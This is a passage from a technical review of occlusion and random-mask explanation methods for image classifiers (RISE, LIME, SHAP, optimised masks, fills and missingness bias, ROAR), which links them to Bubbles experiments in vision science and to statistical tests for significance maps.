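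Because RISE fixes how much of the picture is visible, a network may recognise almost every masked picture, or almost none. Its score then hardly varies, and the map is mostly noise. Bubbles experiments prevent this by adjusting the visible amount. RISE also uses only one grid, so it can't separate the use of fine detail from the use of coarse detail.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a sliding square by deleting pixels in the order of importance each map gave them. If a map is good, the class probability should fall quickly as pixels are deleted. For ResNet-50, the probability averaged 0.108 during deletion with RISE and 0.142 with the sliding square. But RISE used 8,000 masks, while a 64-pixel square moving 8 pixels at a time has only 441 positions inside the picture. RISE's grid cells were also half as wide as the square. The result favours RISE with these settings, but doesn't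 show that random masks are better than a sliding square for the same number of runs.

### A linear fit to random masks

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) had used random masks two years earlier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divided a photograph into superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) and greyed out random sets of them. They fitted a linear model to predict the network's score from which patches were visible. Masked pictures closer to the original count more in the fit, and the linear model uses only a limited number of patches, such as ten.

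LIME and RISE are closely related. If the masks show each region independently with probability *p* and all masks count equally, LIME's linear fit gives each region a weight equal, apart from sampling error, to the mean score when the region is visible minus the mean score when it is hidden. The RISE value is the overall mean score plus (1 − *p*) times that weight, so the two heat maps would look the same.

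The fit can need far fewer masks than RISE because it estimates the effects of all the regions together, while RISE treats the effects of the other regions as noise. If a network just added up the contributions of 49 cells, 50 suitable masks would be enough to recover the map exactly. This advantage shrinks as the regions interact more.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME maps help people notice a bad classifier. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing the maps, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned it and 3 trusted the classifier. The study had no control group that looked at the pictures twice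 without the maps, but the change is large, and the experimenters knew which cue the classifier used.

LIME can find a cue only if covering a patch of the image would remove it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The tint is present across the whole photograph, so no particular patch explains the label.

### Sharing the score with Shapley values

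Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a different way to share out the score, called SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine revealing the regions of a picture one at a time and noting how much the score changes when region *i* appears. The Shapley value of *i* is the average of that change over all possible orders. If there are *m* regions, and *f*(*S*) is the score when only the regions in the set *S* are visible, it is

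*φ*ᵢ = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *m*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where |*S*| is the number of regions in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in *S* come before *i*.

The values add up to the score for the whole picture minus the score when everything is hidden. They are also consistent, meaning that a region's value doesn't fall if the network changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive way of sharing the score that has both properties and gives nothing to absent features.

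A 7 by 7 grid has about 563 trillion combinations of visible cells, so nobody calculates Shapley values exactly for a general network. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates them with a linear fit to random masks, as in LIME, but gives the most weight to masks that show almost everything or almost nothing. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for a picture of a digit.

A region's Shapley value can also be computed exactly from the expected scores under independent random masks. It equals the mean score with the region visible minus the mean score with it hidden, averaged over every visible fraction *p* from 0 to 1.

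A fair division of the score can still be a poor description of the network. Lundberg and Lee asked people to explain a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, because it adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, and the average is 1. People's explanations agreed better with these values than with LIME's. But hiding either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, which gives each an importance of −3. Both numbers are correct, but a reader can't tell from either one that each symptom raises the score when it occurs alone and lowers it when the other is present.

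### Searching for the best mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, did not average over masks at all. They searched for a single good one. In the deletion version, the computer looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse, by minimising

score of the masked picture + *λ* × hidden area,

where *λ* sets the price of hiding more. In the preservation version, it looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is hidden. The search follows the gradient of the score for about 300 steps, so it needs access to the network's weights.

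An unconstrained search finds masks that fool the network. For a picture of a cup, the mask added swirls along the rim instead of hiding the cup. Fong and Vedaldi made this harder by keeping the masks smooth and coarse and shifting them slightly at random during the search. They also checked surprising results by hand. When a mask for "chocolate sauce" covered a spoon, they blurred the spoon and the jar of sauce separately, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more. The training pictures for that class seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

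A different *λ* gives a different mask, and there is no obvious way to choose between them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fixed the visible area instead, found the best mask of that size, and repeated the search for several sizes. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping the best 15 per cent gave a higher score than the whole picture, while blurring about 20 per cent lowered the score as much as blurring everything. Most of the usable evidence was therefore in about a fifth of the picture. It is less clear why the score rose above the original. The mask may have removed distracting objects, or the search may have found a shape that happens to raise the score.

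### Links with vision science, and current use

These papers hardly mention the vision research that preceded them. None of the 151 references in the six papers that introduced the sliding square, LIME, SHAP, RISE and the two kinds of optimised mask is a Bubbles or classification-image study. The closest is a 2006 paper on receptive fields, cited by Zeiler and Fergus. Petsiuk and colleagues derived the RISE formula from the definition of a conditional average, so they may well have arrived at it independently.

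Some computing researchers did know about Bubbles, however, and used the technique to study people rather than networks. *BubbleView* (2017), which describes a tool that lets people click on a blurred image to reveal parts of it, credits the idea to Gosselin and Schyns. It also cites a 2013 study by Deng and colleagues in which people chose where to place the bubbles.

Methods from 2013 to 2019 are still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE, with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, as a standard for judging methods that use a network's internals. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) applied LIME, Grad-CAM and masks of several sizes to networks that predict how authentic a picture looks to people. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods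 for object detectors, includes RISE.

Muzellec and colleagues applied 12 mapping methods, including occlusion, to 11 networks. Changing the method altered a network's maps far more than retraining the network did. The methods do not all measure the same thing, and an example with two regions is enough to show how much their results can differ.

### Different networks, identical maps

Suppose a picture has two useful regions, A and B. One network gives a score of 1 if at least one region is visible, and 0 otherwise. A second gives 1 only if both are visible. A third adds half a point for each visible region. All three give 1 for the whole picture and 0 for a blank one.

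Covering only region A leaves the first network's score at 1 because B is still visible, so A has an importance of 0. The second network's score falls to 0, so A has an importance of 1. The same is true of B. An occlusion map of the first network is therefore blank, even though the network uses only these two regions.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose important features they knew, and it recovered more than 90 per cent of those features on average. Removing one feature at a time worked much less well for decision trees, because removing a single feature often left the prediction unchanged.

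If random masks show each region with probability *p*, the first network always scores 1 when A is visible. When A is hidden, it scores 1 only if B is visible, so its mean score is *p*. The difference is 1 − *p*. The second network has a mean score of *p* when A is visible and 0 when A is hidden, a difference of *p*. When *p* is one half, both differences are one half.

The Shapley value of A is the average of what it adds over the two possible orders. In the first network, A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. In the second network these values are swapped, so the average is one half in both cases.

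| Importance of region A | Either region is enough | Needs both regions | Adds half for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering A alone | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Random masks, visible minus hidden | 1 − *p* | *p* | ½ |
| Random masks with *p* = ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Smallest region to hide for a score of 0 | A and B | A or B | A and B |
| Smallest region to keep for a score of 1 | A or B | A and B | A and B |

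The unscaled RISE values at *p* = ½ are 1 at A and B and 0.75 elsewhere for the first network, and 0.5 and 0.25 for the second. But A and B are 0.25 above the background in both maps, and the maps become identical once a program stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest.

The last two rows show that optimised masks can distinguish all three networks if the experimenter runs both the deletion and the preservation search. Either search alone cannot distinguish two of the networks, and may mark only one of two equally important regions.

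### Choosing the masks

The best mask size depends on the features, which the experimenter usually doesn't know in advance. A square that covers one eye may have no effect if the other eye is enough, while a larger one that covers both may lower the score sharply. Using at least two sizes is therefore useful. If only the larger squares lower the score, this suggests that neighbouring regions can replace each other. Small cells locate features more precisely, and *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends them for pictures with several objects. But if the cells are much smaller than the features, almost every mask shows part of every feature, and the score may hardly change.

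The visible fraction, *p*, determines which kind of network gives a clear map. If a network needs five regions to be visible at once, the difference for each is *p*⁴, which is 0.06 when half the picture is visible and 0.41 when 80 per cent is visible. If any one of the five is enough, the difference is (1 − *p*)⁴, and 20 per cent is the better choice. An experimenter who doesn't know which case applies should try both a low and a high fraction.

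A good starting point is the visible fraction that puts the mean score halfway between the scores for a blank and a whole picture, much as the adjustment in Bubbles keeps people between guessing and perfect performance. The first two-region network needs 29 per cent visible to reach that point, and the second needs 71 per cent. Each region then has a difference of 0.71 in both networks, more than the 0.5 at *p* = ½. The fraction required is also a clue to how the network combines the regions.

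*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* gives some evidence that hiding each cell with the usual probability of 0.5 is not always best. The four highest-scoring RISE settings for networks that play video games used probabilities of 0.7 to 0.9 and 2,500 or 3,000 masks. A setting with a probability of 0.5 and 1,000 masks scored 2.66 instead of 3.21, but took 1.5 seconds instead of 5.1.

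The number of masks needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If the scores have a standard deviation of *s*, and each of *N* masks leaves a region visible with probability *p*, the difference between the mean scores with the region visible and hidden has a standard error of about *s* ÷ √(*Np*(1 − *p*)). With a standard deviation of 0.3 and half the picture visible, it takes 3,600 masks for a difference of 0.05 to be five standard errors above zero. This is close to the 4,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used for one of their networks. A difference of 0.02 would take 22,500.

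### Hiding regions in pairs

The most direct way to tell the networks apart is to hide A and B separately and then together, and calculate

interaction = score of whole picture − score without A − score without B + score without both.

For the network that needs either region, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For the one that needs both, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the one that adds them, it is 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0. A negative interaction means the regions can replace each other, and a positive one means their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

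A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells. Testing every pair, every single cell and the whole picture takes 1,226 runs of the network, fewer than an ordinary RISE map requires.

An experimenter who already has a RISE map needs no new runs. They can sort the stored masks into four groups, according to whether only A, only B, both or neither was visible, and put the groups' mean scores into the same formula. A Bubbles mask with many holes also shows features in combination, and the interactions are lost only when the experimenter averages over the combinations. Muzellec and colleagues suggest instead that Bubbles may miss interactions because it samples features in isolation.

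Sorting random masks can also detect interactions that are missed by hiding a pair of regions in an otherwise complete picture. If any one of three regions is enough for a score of 1, hiding two of them leaves the score unchanged, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Random masks that show each region half the time also hide the third region in half the cases where the first two are hidden. The mean score in those cases is therefore 0.5, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. But the interaction is estimated less precisely than a single region's importance. With 4,000 masks and a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group, its standard error is about 0.019, twice as large.

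## Choosing what replaces the hidden pixels

All these calculations treat a covered region as missing, but an ordinary image classifier has no way to represent a missing pixel. Every pixel has some value, and the network responds to whatever the experimenter puts there, including the colour, shape and four sharp edges of a grey square.

Even a linear network's map depends on the fill. Covering a region lowers the score by the sum of *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) over its pixels, where *w*ᵢ is the network's weight, *x*ᵢ the image's value and *r*ᵢ the fill's value at pixel *i*. If white is 1, grey is 0 and black is −1, covering a white pixel that has a weight of 2 lowers the score by 2 with a grey fill, by 4 with a black fill and by 0 with a white fill. A region that already has the fill's colour gets an importance of zero however much the network relies on it, so covering black sunglasses with a black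 square may not change the score.

### Three faults

A fill can itself be evidence for a class. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, blacked out the main object in photographs and found that ResNet-50 often labelled a prairie grouse "black grouse". The outline matters too, because a hole shaped like sunglasses suggests sunglasses. Experimenters can detect this fault by changing the colour or shape of the mask and checking whether the wrong answers change.

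A masked picture is also off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the pictures in the network's training set. The score may fall simply because the picture is strange, in which case covering a patch of empty background also lowers the score.

Hiding one cue can also make the network rely on another that has no effect when the whole picture is visible, much as people seem to have switched corners in the experiment with fat and thin squares. A more realistic fill doesn't prevent this, because the first cue is still missing.

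To isolate the effect of the outline, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid each object with a mask of exactly its shape, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask hides the same area, but its outline is meaningless and it uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy normally rises. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy rose much less with grey or black fill than with a method that keeps the mask out of the network's calculations, because the intact outline had already been helping the network guess the hidden object.

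### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) called the distortion that a fill causes "missingness bias". They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer of similar size. The transformer cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, labels each with its position and processes them as a set. Because the set can have any size, an experimenter can drop patches instead of painting over them. A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid, so it needs a value for every pixel.

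The researchers removed patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping them from the transformer's input. When a random half of each picture was removed, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's stayed spread across the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least important patches first. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones.

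This comparison changes the architecture and the fill together, but a further experiment separates them. With blacked-out patches, the transformer was still much less biased than ResNet-50, so much of its advantage comes from the architecture, though dropping the patches reduced its bias further. For ResNet-50, filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per picture or a random colour for every pixel gave results close to those for black.

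Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, which gives convolutional networks something similar to dropping patches. It applies the mask again at every layer and pads the edge of the visible part with averages of neighbouring values, so the network never processes a painted square. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over hidden fractions from none of the picture to all of it.

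| Order in which 16 by 16 patches disappear | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Most important first | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Least important first | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

When hidden patches were filled with black or grey, hiding random patches did more damage than hiding the most important ones first. Lost content can't explain this, because losing the important patches should do more damage. Balasubramanian and Feizi's explanation is that scattered squares look like a maze or crossword, while the important patches lie next to each other and form one large blot. With layer masking, hiding the important patches first did more damage, as expected. The same was true even with black when the patches were irregular superpixels instead of squares, which supports their explanation.

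The bias also affects maps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps of ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the most important patches in any two maps agreed little more than random selections would. They then found that hiding the patches ranked highest by ResNet-50's own map changed its answers no faster than using another network's map or a random one. This second result shows that the test failed, but not that the maps were worthless, because the test also used black patches, which disrupted the network's answers wherever they were. For the transformer with dropped patches, using its own map changed the answers fastest.

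### Retraining on masked pictures

If a network fails on masked pictures because they are unfamiliar, one remedy is to train it on them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on whole pictures classified 76.7 per cent of whole test pictures correctly, but only 0.5 per cent of masked ones. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on masked pictures classified 63.5 per cent of masked ones correctly. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

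ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a test of attribution maps. The experimenter removes the pixels that a map ranks highest from every training and test picture, trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy means a better score for the map. Three common gradient-based maps scored no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did no better than random choice, but a version that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better.

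ROAR tests what information is available, not what the original network used. Suppose regions A and B each reveal the class but the network uses only A, so a correct map marks A. Hiding A reduces the original network to guessing, but a new network learns to use B and is right every time, so ROAR gives the correct map no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the original one and that redundant features can hide each other. They suggest removing more of the picture until accuracy drops, but this measures when the last copy of the information disappears.

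Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the difference with artificial data. Each example had 16 features, and only four contained a signal. All 16 also contained the same random noise, in different amounts, which was about ten times as strong as the signal. They deliberately ranked the 12 features without a signal as most important. Removing those features quickly lowered the original linear model's accuracy, but the accuracy of a retrained model didn't fall until they began removing the other four. They took this as a success for retraining, because it exposed a bad ranking.

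But a linear model fitted to such data gives weight to the 12 features, since subtracting them cancels the disturbance. The original model did use them, much as a person uses the fixed line in the vernier task, so testing without retraining gave the right answer about that model. The retrained model could cancel the disturbance with the four informative features alone, so retraining gave the right answer about the data.

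Song, Cha and Seo (2023) proved in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a map can score better on ROAR after losing all its information about the network. In their example, a picture has two random pixels and the label is the value of the first. A map that always marks the first pixel, whatever the network does, gets a perfect score, while a map that correctly shows a network's reliance on the second pixel scores worse.

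They also found that blurring a map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the network. Blurred maps remove connected areas, which lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, a retrained network was still 62 per cent accurate when a random 90 per cent of the pixels were removed, but only 5 per cent accurate when a single block of the same size was removed.

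The mask itself can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a retrained network can learn to infer the class from the positions of the removed pixels. The paper's alternative test, ROAD, fills in those pixels in a way meant to make the mask harder to detect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD for that reason. But blurring an attribution map also improved its ROAD score in 78 of Song, Cha and Seo's 81 comparisons.

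*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the leak by training networks on pictures with one patch deleted, chosen without regard to the content so that the mask can't reveal the class. If the network people will actually use is trained this way from the start, the maps also describe that network. The loss of accuracy can be small. In an experiment with CIFAR-10's small photographs, a network trained and tested with a random fifth of the pixels removed scored 94.2 per cent, against 95.2 per cent for one trained and tested on whole pictures.

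### Accurate answers from meaningless pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) reported that experiment in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They mainly wanted to know how little of a picture a network needs. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they repeatedly replaced the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until 5 per cent of the pixels remained, about 51 of 1,024. They also asked four people to classify 100 such pictures.

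| Observer | Whole pictures | Chosen 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 trained on whole pictures | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| ResNet18 trained on pictures of the kind tested | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% | not tested |

Guessing would give 10 per cent, so people could recognise almost nothing from pixels that were enough for the network. The figure for people with whole pictures is an earlier estimate. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9 per cent of a picture to reach 90 per cent confidence. The pixels that were enough for the answer "traffic light" were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation and conclude that networks base their decisions on patterns that are meaningless to people.

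The experiment shows that the chosen pixels are sufficient for classification, but not that the network relies on them when it sees the whole picture. Gosselin and Schyns's test with partial faces had the same limit. The search also tried very many masks on one network and kept those that worked. Another ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different starting point, classified only 25.8 per cent of the chosen subsets correctly, so the subsets depended heavily on the peculiarities of the first network.

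Carter and colleagues answer that networks trained from scratch on the subsets reach about 95 per cent, so the patterns must be real properties of the data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the first network selected the pixels that supported its own answer, and their arrangement may reveal that answer whatever their colours. An experimenter could check this by training a network on the masks alone, with every visible pixel set to the same colour. The random subsets don't have this problem, and retraining on them raised accuracy from 10 to 51 per cent, which again shows how much of a network's failure can come from unfamiliar input.

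### Generated fills

A generative model can paint something plausible into the gap. In principle, the experimenter averages the network's probability over everything that might have been there:

P(class | visible part) = average of P(class | visible part + fill), over fills that are plausible given the visible part.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, compared six fills: the average colour, blur, noise, the average of nearby visible pixels, and the output of two generative models. With each, they searched for the smallest region that kept the correct class's score high. The stronger generator gave the most concentrated maps of these regions, with the fewest marks outside the object. But boxes drawn around its maps failed to match the object's true position in 57.0 per cent of pictures, against 53.1 per cent for the average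 colour and 46.7 per cent for nearby pixels. A box always placed in the centre failed in 46.9 per cent.

Chang and colleagues reply that a network may need only a small part of an object, so a good map need not fill the box. That is reasonable, but it means the position test can't show which fill is better. They also found that, after random masking, the classifier gave the correct class a higher probability with generated fills than with grey, blur or noise. This may be because the generator made the picture less strange or because it put the hidden object back.

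Balasubramanian and Feizi warn about the second possibility. If the mask hides a dog's snout, the most plausible fill is another snout. A good generator will replace a hidden left eye with one that matches the right eye. The score then barely changes, so the left eye appears unimportant even if the network looks at nothing else. The change in score measures what a region adds beyond what the rest of the picture implies.

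Generators have improved since 2018, and *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that they keep masked pictures in-distribution. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses one in LIME and lets the experimenter enlarge the masks, which can cover leftover edges from which a generator might reconstruct the object. Better generators don't remove the problem, since a perfect one would restore a hidden snout every time the rest of the picture made it predictable. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a generator to change the picture towards the network's second-ranked class, and fills at most half the picture because beyond that the generator often just adds another object.

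### Correcting the scores instead

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a recent approach that changes neither the fill nor the network. The researchers trained a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. In one example, it correctly answered "tumour" for the whole scan, but "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. Blacking out patches can therefore bias a transformer's answers too.

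Their remedy replaces the network's raw scores *s* for a masked picture with *Ws* + *b*, where the matrix *W* and the list of constants *b* are the same for every picture. They choose *W* and *b* so that the corrected predictions for masked pictures match the network's uncorrected predictions for whole ones as closely as possible. This often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. In XGBoost, a program for tables of data, built-in support for missing data made the bias worse on two medical datasets, so such support is not a reliable fix.

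This shows that much of the bias can be a simple pull towards one answer, which a formula can undo, so the bias does not always lie deep in the network. But the measure of bias compares only how often each answer occurs. If a network classifies half the whole scans and 90 per cent of the masked ones as healthy, the measure is 0.37. A network that labelled scans at random, half of them as healthy, would score a perfect zero. Sridhar and colleagues also report better accuracy on masked inputs, which is stronger evidence.

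The correction has limits. It trains the scores towards "tumour" even when the mask hides the tumour. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, *W* and *b* would contain about a million numbers, which creates a risk of overfitting. If the correction only added a constant to the raw scores of all masked pictures, a LIME map made from those scores would not change.

### Which fill to use

| Choice | In its favour | Sign that it has failed |
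|---|---|---|
| Grey or the dataset's average colour | simple and repeatable | answers gather in a few classes; covering background lowers the score |
| The region's own average colour | no abrupt change of colour | the network still recognises a picture with every region averaged |
| Blur | less bias than a flat colour | the network still recognises a fully blurred picture |
| Noise | no single colour to favour a class | the map changes with a fresh sample of noise |
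| Generated content | looks natural | the hidden object returns, or a new one appears |
| Dropped patches | no painted colour or edges | the mix of answers shifts when random patches disappear |
| Training with masks | masked pictures are familiar | the new network treats whole pictures differently, or can answer from the mask alone |

LIME's software by default replaces a hidden region with the region's own average colour. Blur needs particular care because it removes only fine detail. In a linear network, the drop in the score after blurring a region equals the contribution of that detail, so a region whose coarse colours determine the answer looks unimportant. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in their fully blurred pictures.

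For a transformer, dropping patches is the best starting point. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still relies on it, and gives examples where transformers classify a masked picture correctly and ResNet-50 does not. But its claim that dropping patches causes no missingness bias is too strong. The remaining patches keep their position labels, so the gaps are detectable in principle, and a set with half its patches missing is unusual input.

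For other networks, it is safer to use two fills that fail in different ways, such as the average colour and generated content. If a region matters with both, its importance is unlikely to come from either fill. The choice of fill also affects which explanation method appears best. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) addressed the disagreement between rankings made with different fills and checked their remedy on 40 fills.

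### Did machine learning repeat an error from 2004?

Reading an occlusion map as a description of how a network processes the whole picture carries the risk that Murray and Gold warned about in 2004. Hooker, Chang, Jain and their colleagues seem to have identified this problem in networks without drawing on that debate. Their papers cite no study that used Bubbles or classification images.

But machine learning only partly repeated a known error. Murray and Gold were concerned with changes of strategy, while ResNet-50's worst failures came from responding to the mask as if it were an object. Machine-learning researchers also noticed their version of the error fairly soon. According to Song, Cha and Seo, two papers pointed out in 2017, four years after Zeiler and Fergus's grey square, that a falling score might reflect strange input instead of an important region.

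People and networks both fall back on a second cue when the first is hidden. A person may learn something from the first few hundred masks, but testing doesn't change a network, so the experimenter can hide each cue alone, then both, with as many fills as necessary.

In this respect, participants in a Bubbles experiment are more like a retrained network than an original one. Bonnar and colleagues' participants practised on hundreds of masked faces before the main trials, so the experimenters could no longer compare them with untrained versions of themselves. With a network, the experimenter can keep the original, train a copy on masked pictures and compare the two on whole pictures.

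Networks can be tested quickly, so Murray and Gold's mild variations in contrast are also practical, but they measure only the network's response to small changes. As Balasubramanian and Feizi point out, a network can be insensitive to small changes in a region and still depend heavily on it.

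## Testing whether a map shows more than chance

An experiment with noise or masks produces a map even when the observer answers at random. The average of many noise images is never perfectly uniform, and stretching its contrast to the display's full range turns small random variations into bright and dark patches. Someone who expects an eye or a letter may well see one in those patches.

### A letter in the noise

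People can be quite sure that they see patterns in noise. *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2003) reported the experiment in which each person's map showed an S after 20,000 images of pure noise, each 50 by 50 pixels. The participants firmly believed that they had seen the letter, and in a second experiment people saw a smile on a face. The S in each map could only have come from that person's choices, so it reflects the template the person used for the letter. The blog Cogsci.nl describes a similar study by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns (2012), in which the outlines of faces emerged from the noise that individual participants had picked.

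The participants in the experiment were wrong about every image because they knew what to look for and each image matched it slightly by chance. A researcher who hopes to find an S in a noisy average can make the same mistake. The S in the maps is good evidence because it depends on thousands of consistent choices, and a test has to establish that consistency without relying on how the map looks.

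### Correcting for thousands of pixels

The simplest test divides the map's value at each pixel by its standard error. The result is a z-score, which for random answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single z-score beyond ±1.96 has a probability of 0.05, but a map contains many pixels. If the observer answers at random and the map has 4,096 independent pixels, the expected results are:

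| Threshold | Chance per pixel | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.96 | 0.05 | 205 | almost 100% |
| ±3.29 | 0.001 | 4 | 98% |
| ±4.37 | 0.05 ÷ 4,096 | 0.05 | 5% |

The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Without it, many of the marked pixels can be false positives even when the map contains a real signal. If the observer uses 200 pixels and the test marks them all, a threshold of ±1.96 also marks about 195 of the other 3,896, so almost half the marked pixels are false positives.

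Smoothing makes the false positives more convincing, because neighbouring pixels now rise and fall together and chance produces blobs the size of an eye instead of isolated dots. It also makes the Bonferroni correction too strict, since 4,096 smoothed pixels no longer amount to 4,096 separate tests. In *Accurate statistical tests for smooth classification images*, published in 2005, Chauvin, Worsley and colleagues dealt with both problems by using random field theory, which brain-imaging researchers already relied on. The theory treats a map made by chance as a smooth random surface and estimates how often its highest peak will pass a given height. For a square map with sides of *L* pixels, the expected number of peaks above a high threshold *t* is roughly

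0.176 × (*L*/*F*)² × *t* × exp(−*t*²/2),

plus a small correction for the edges. Here *F* is the width of the smoothing filter at half its height, and the map is scaled so that chance gives each point a standard deviation of 1. If *L* is 64 and *F* is 8, a threshold of about ±3.9 keeps the chance of any false peak at 5 per cent, compared with ±4.37 for unsmoothed pixels.

Counting the map as 64 independent tests, one for each 8 by 8 block, sets the threshold too low. About one map in four made from random answers would pass the resulting threshold of ±3.36, because a peak can occur anywhere and not only at the centre of a block. Nichols and Hayasaka, who compared such tests on brain images, also found that the idea of an equivalent number of independent tests has limits. Worsley (2005) reports in *An improved theoretical P-value for SPMs based on discrete local maxima* that the random field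 formula is accurate for heavily smoothed maps and the Bonferroni correction for barely smoothed ones, and offers a method for maps in between.

Chauvin and colleagues also offered a cluster test, which sets a lower threshold and checks whether a connected region above it is larger than chance would produce. This test is better suited than the pixel test to a faint signal spread over a wide area, but less suited to a small, strong one. A significant cluster shows only that there is a signal somewhere in the region, so it can't establish that the observer used the corner of the mouth in particular. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Journal Club on "Cluster Failure"* discusses a check of this kind of test on brain scans, with about 3 million group analyses, in which a lenient initial threshold of *p* = 0.01 led to unacceptably many false positives.

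### Shuffling the responses

A permutation test avoids most of these assumptions. The experimenter keeps the noise images or masks in order, shuffles the responses among trials with the same signal, and computes a new map with the same smoothing. Any link between stimulus and response is now accidental. The experimenter records the map's largest absolute z-score and repeats the procedure, say, 1,000 times. A pixel in the real map is significant at 0.05 if its absolute z-score exceeds the largest value in 95 per cent of the shuffled maps. Using the largest value from each shuffled map corrects for testing many pixels. In Nichols and Hayasaka's comparison, permutation did substantially better than random field theory when maps were not very smooth and there were few observations.

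The test assumes that, without a real effect, the responses could have come in any order. A Bubbles experiment can break this assumption if the number of holes changes during the session. People are correct more often when there are more holes, so every point is visible more often on correct trials, even points that don't help. Shuffling responses only among trials with similar numbers of holes prevents this.

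Shuffled maps also allow a fair test by eye. The researcher mixes the real map with 19 shuffled ones and asks someone who has not seen any of them to pick the one that shows the letter. A person guessing at random would pick the real map one time in 20.

### How much signal one person's image holds

Social psychologists use added noise to study how people imagine kinds of people, such as a typical man or a trustworthy person. They usually start from a blurred average face, called the base face, and show it twice on each trial, once with a noise pattern added and once with the same pattern subtracted. The participant picks the face that looks, for example, more female. The researcher averages the chosen patterns and adds the result to the base face.

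Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, proposed a single number, infoVal, for how much signal one participant's image holds. It starts from the length of the averaged noise, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Consistent choices reinforce each other and make the average longer, while random ones mostly cancel. The computer simulates 10,000 participants who choose at random from the same stimuli, and then calculates

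infoVal = (observed length − median simulated length) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD),

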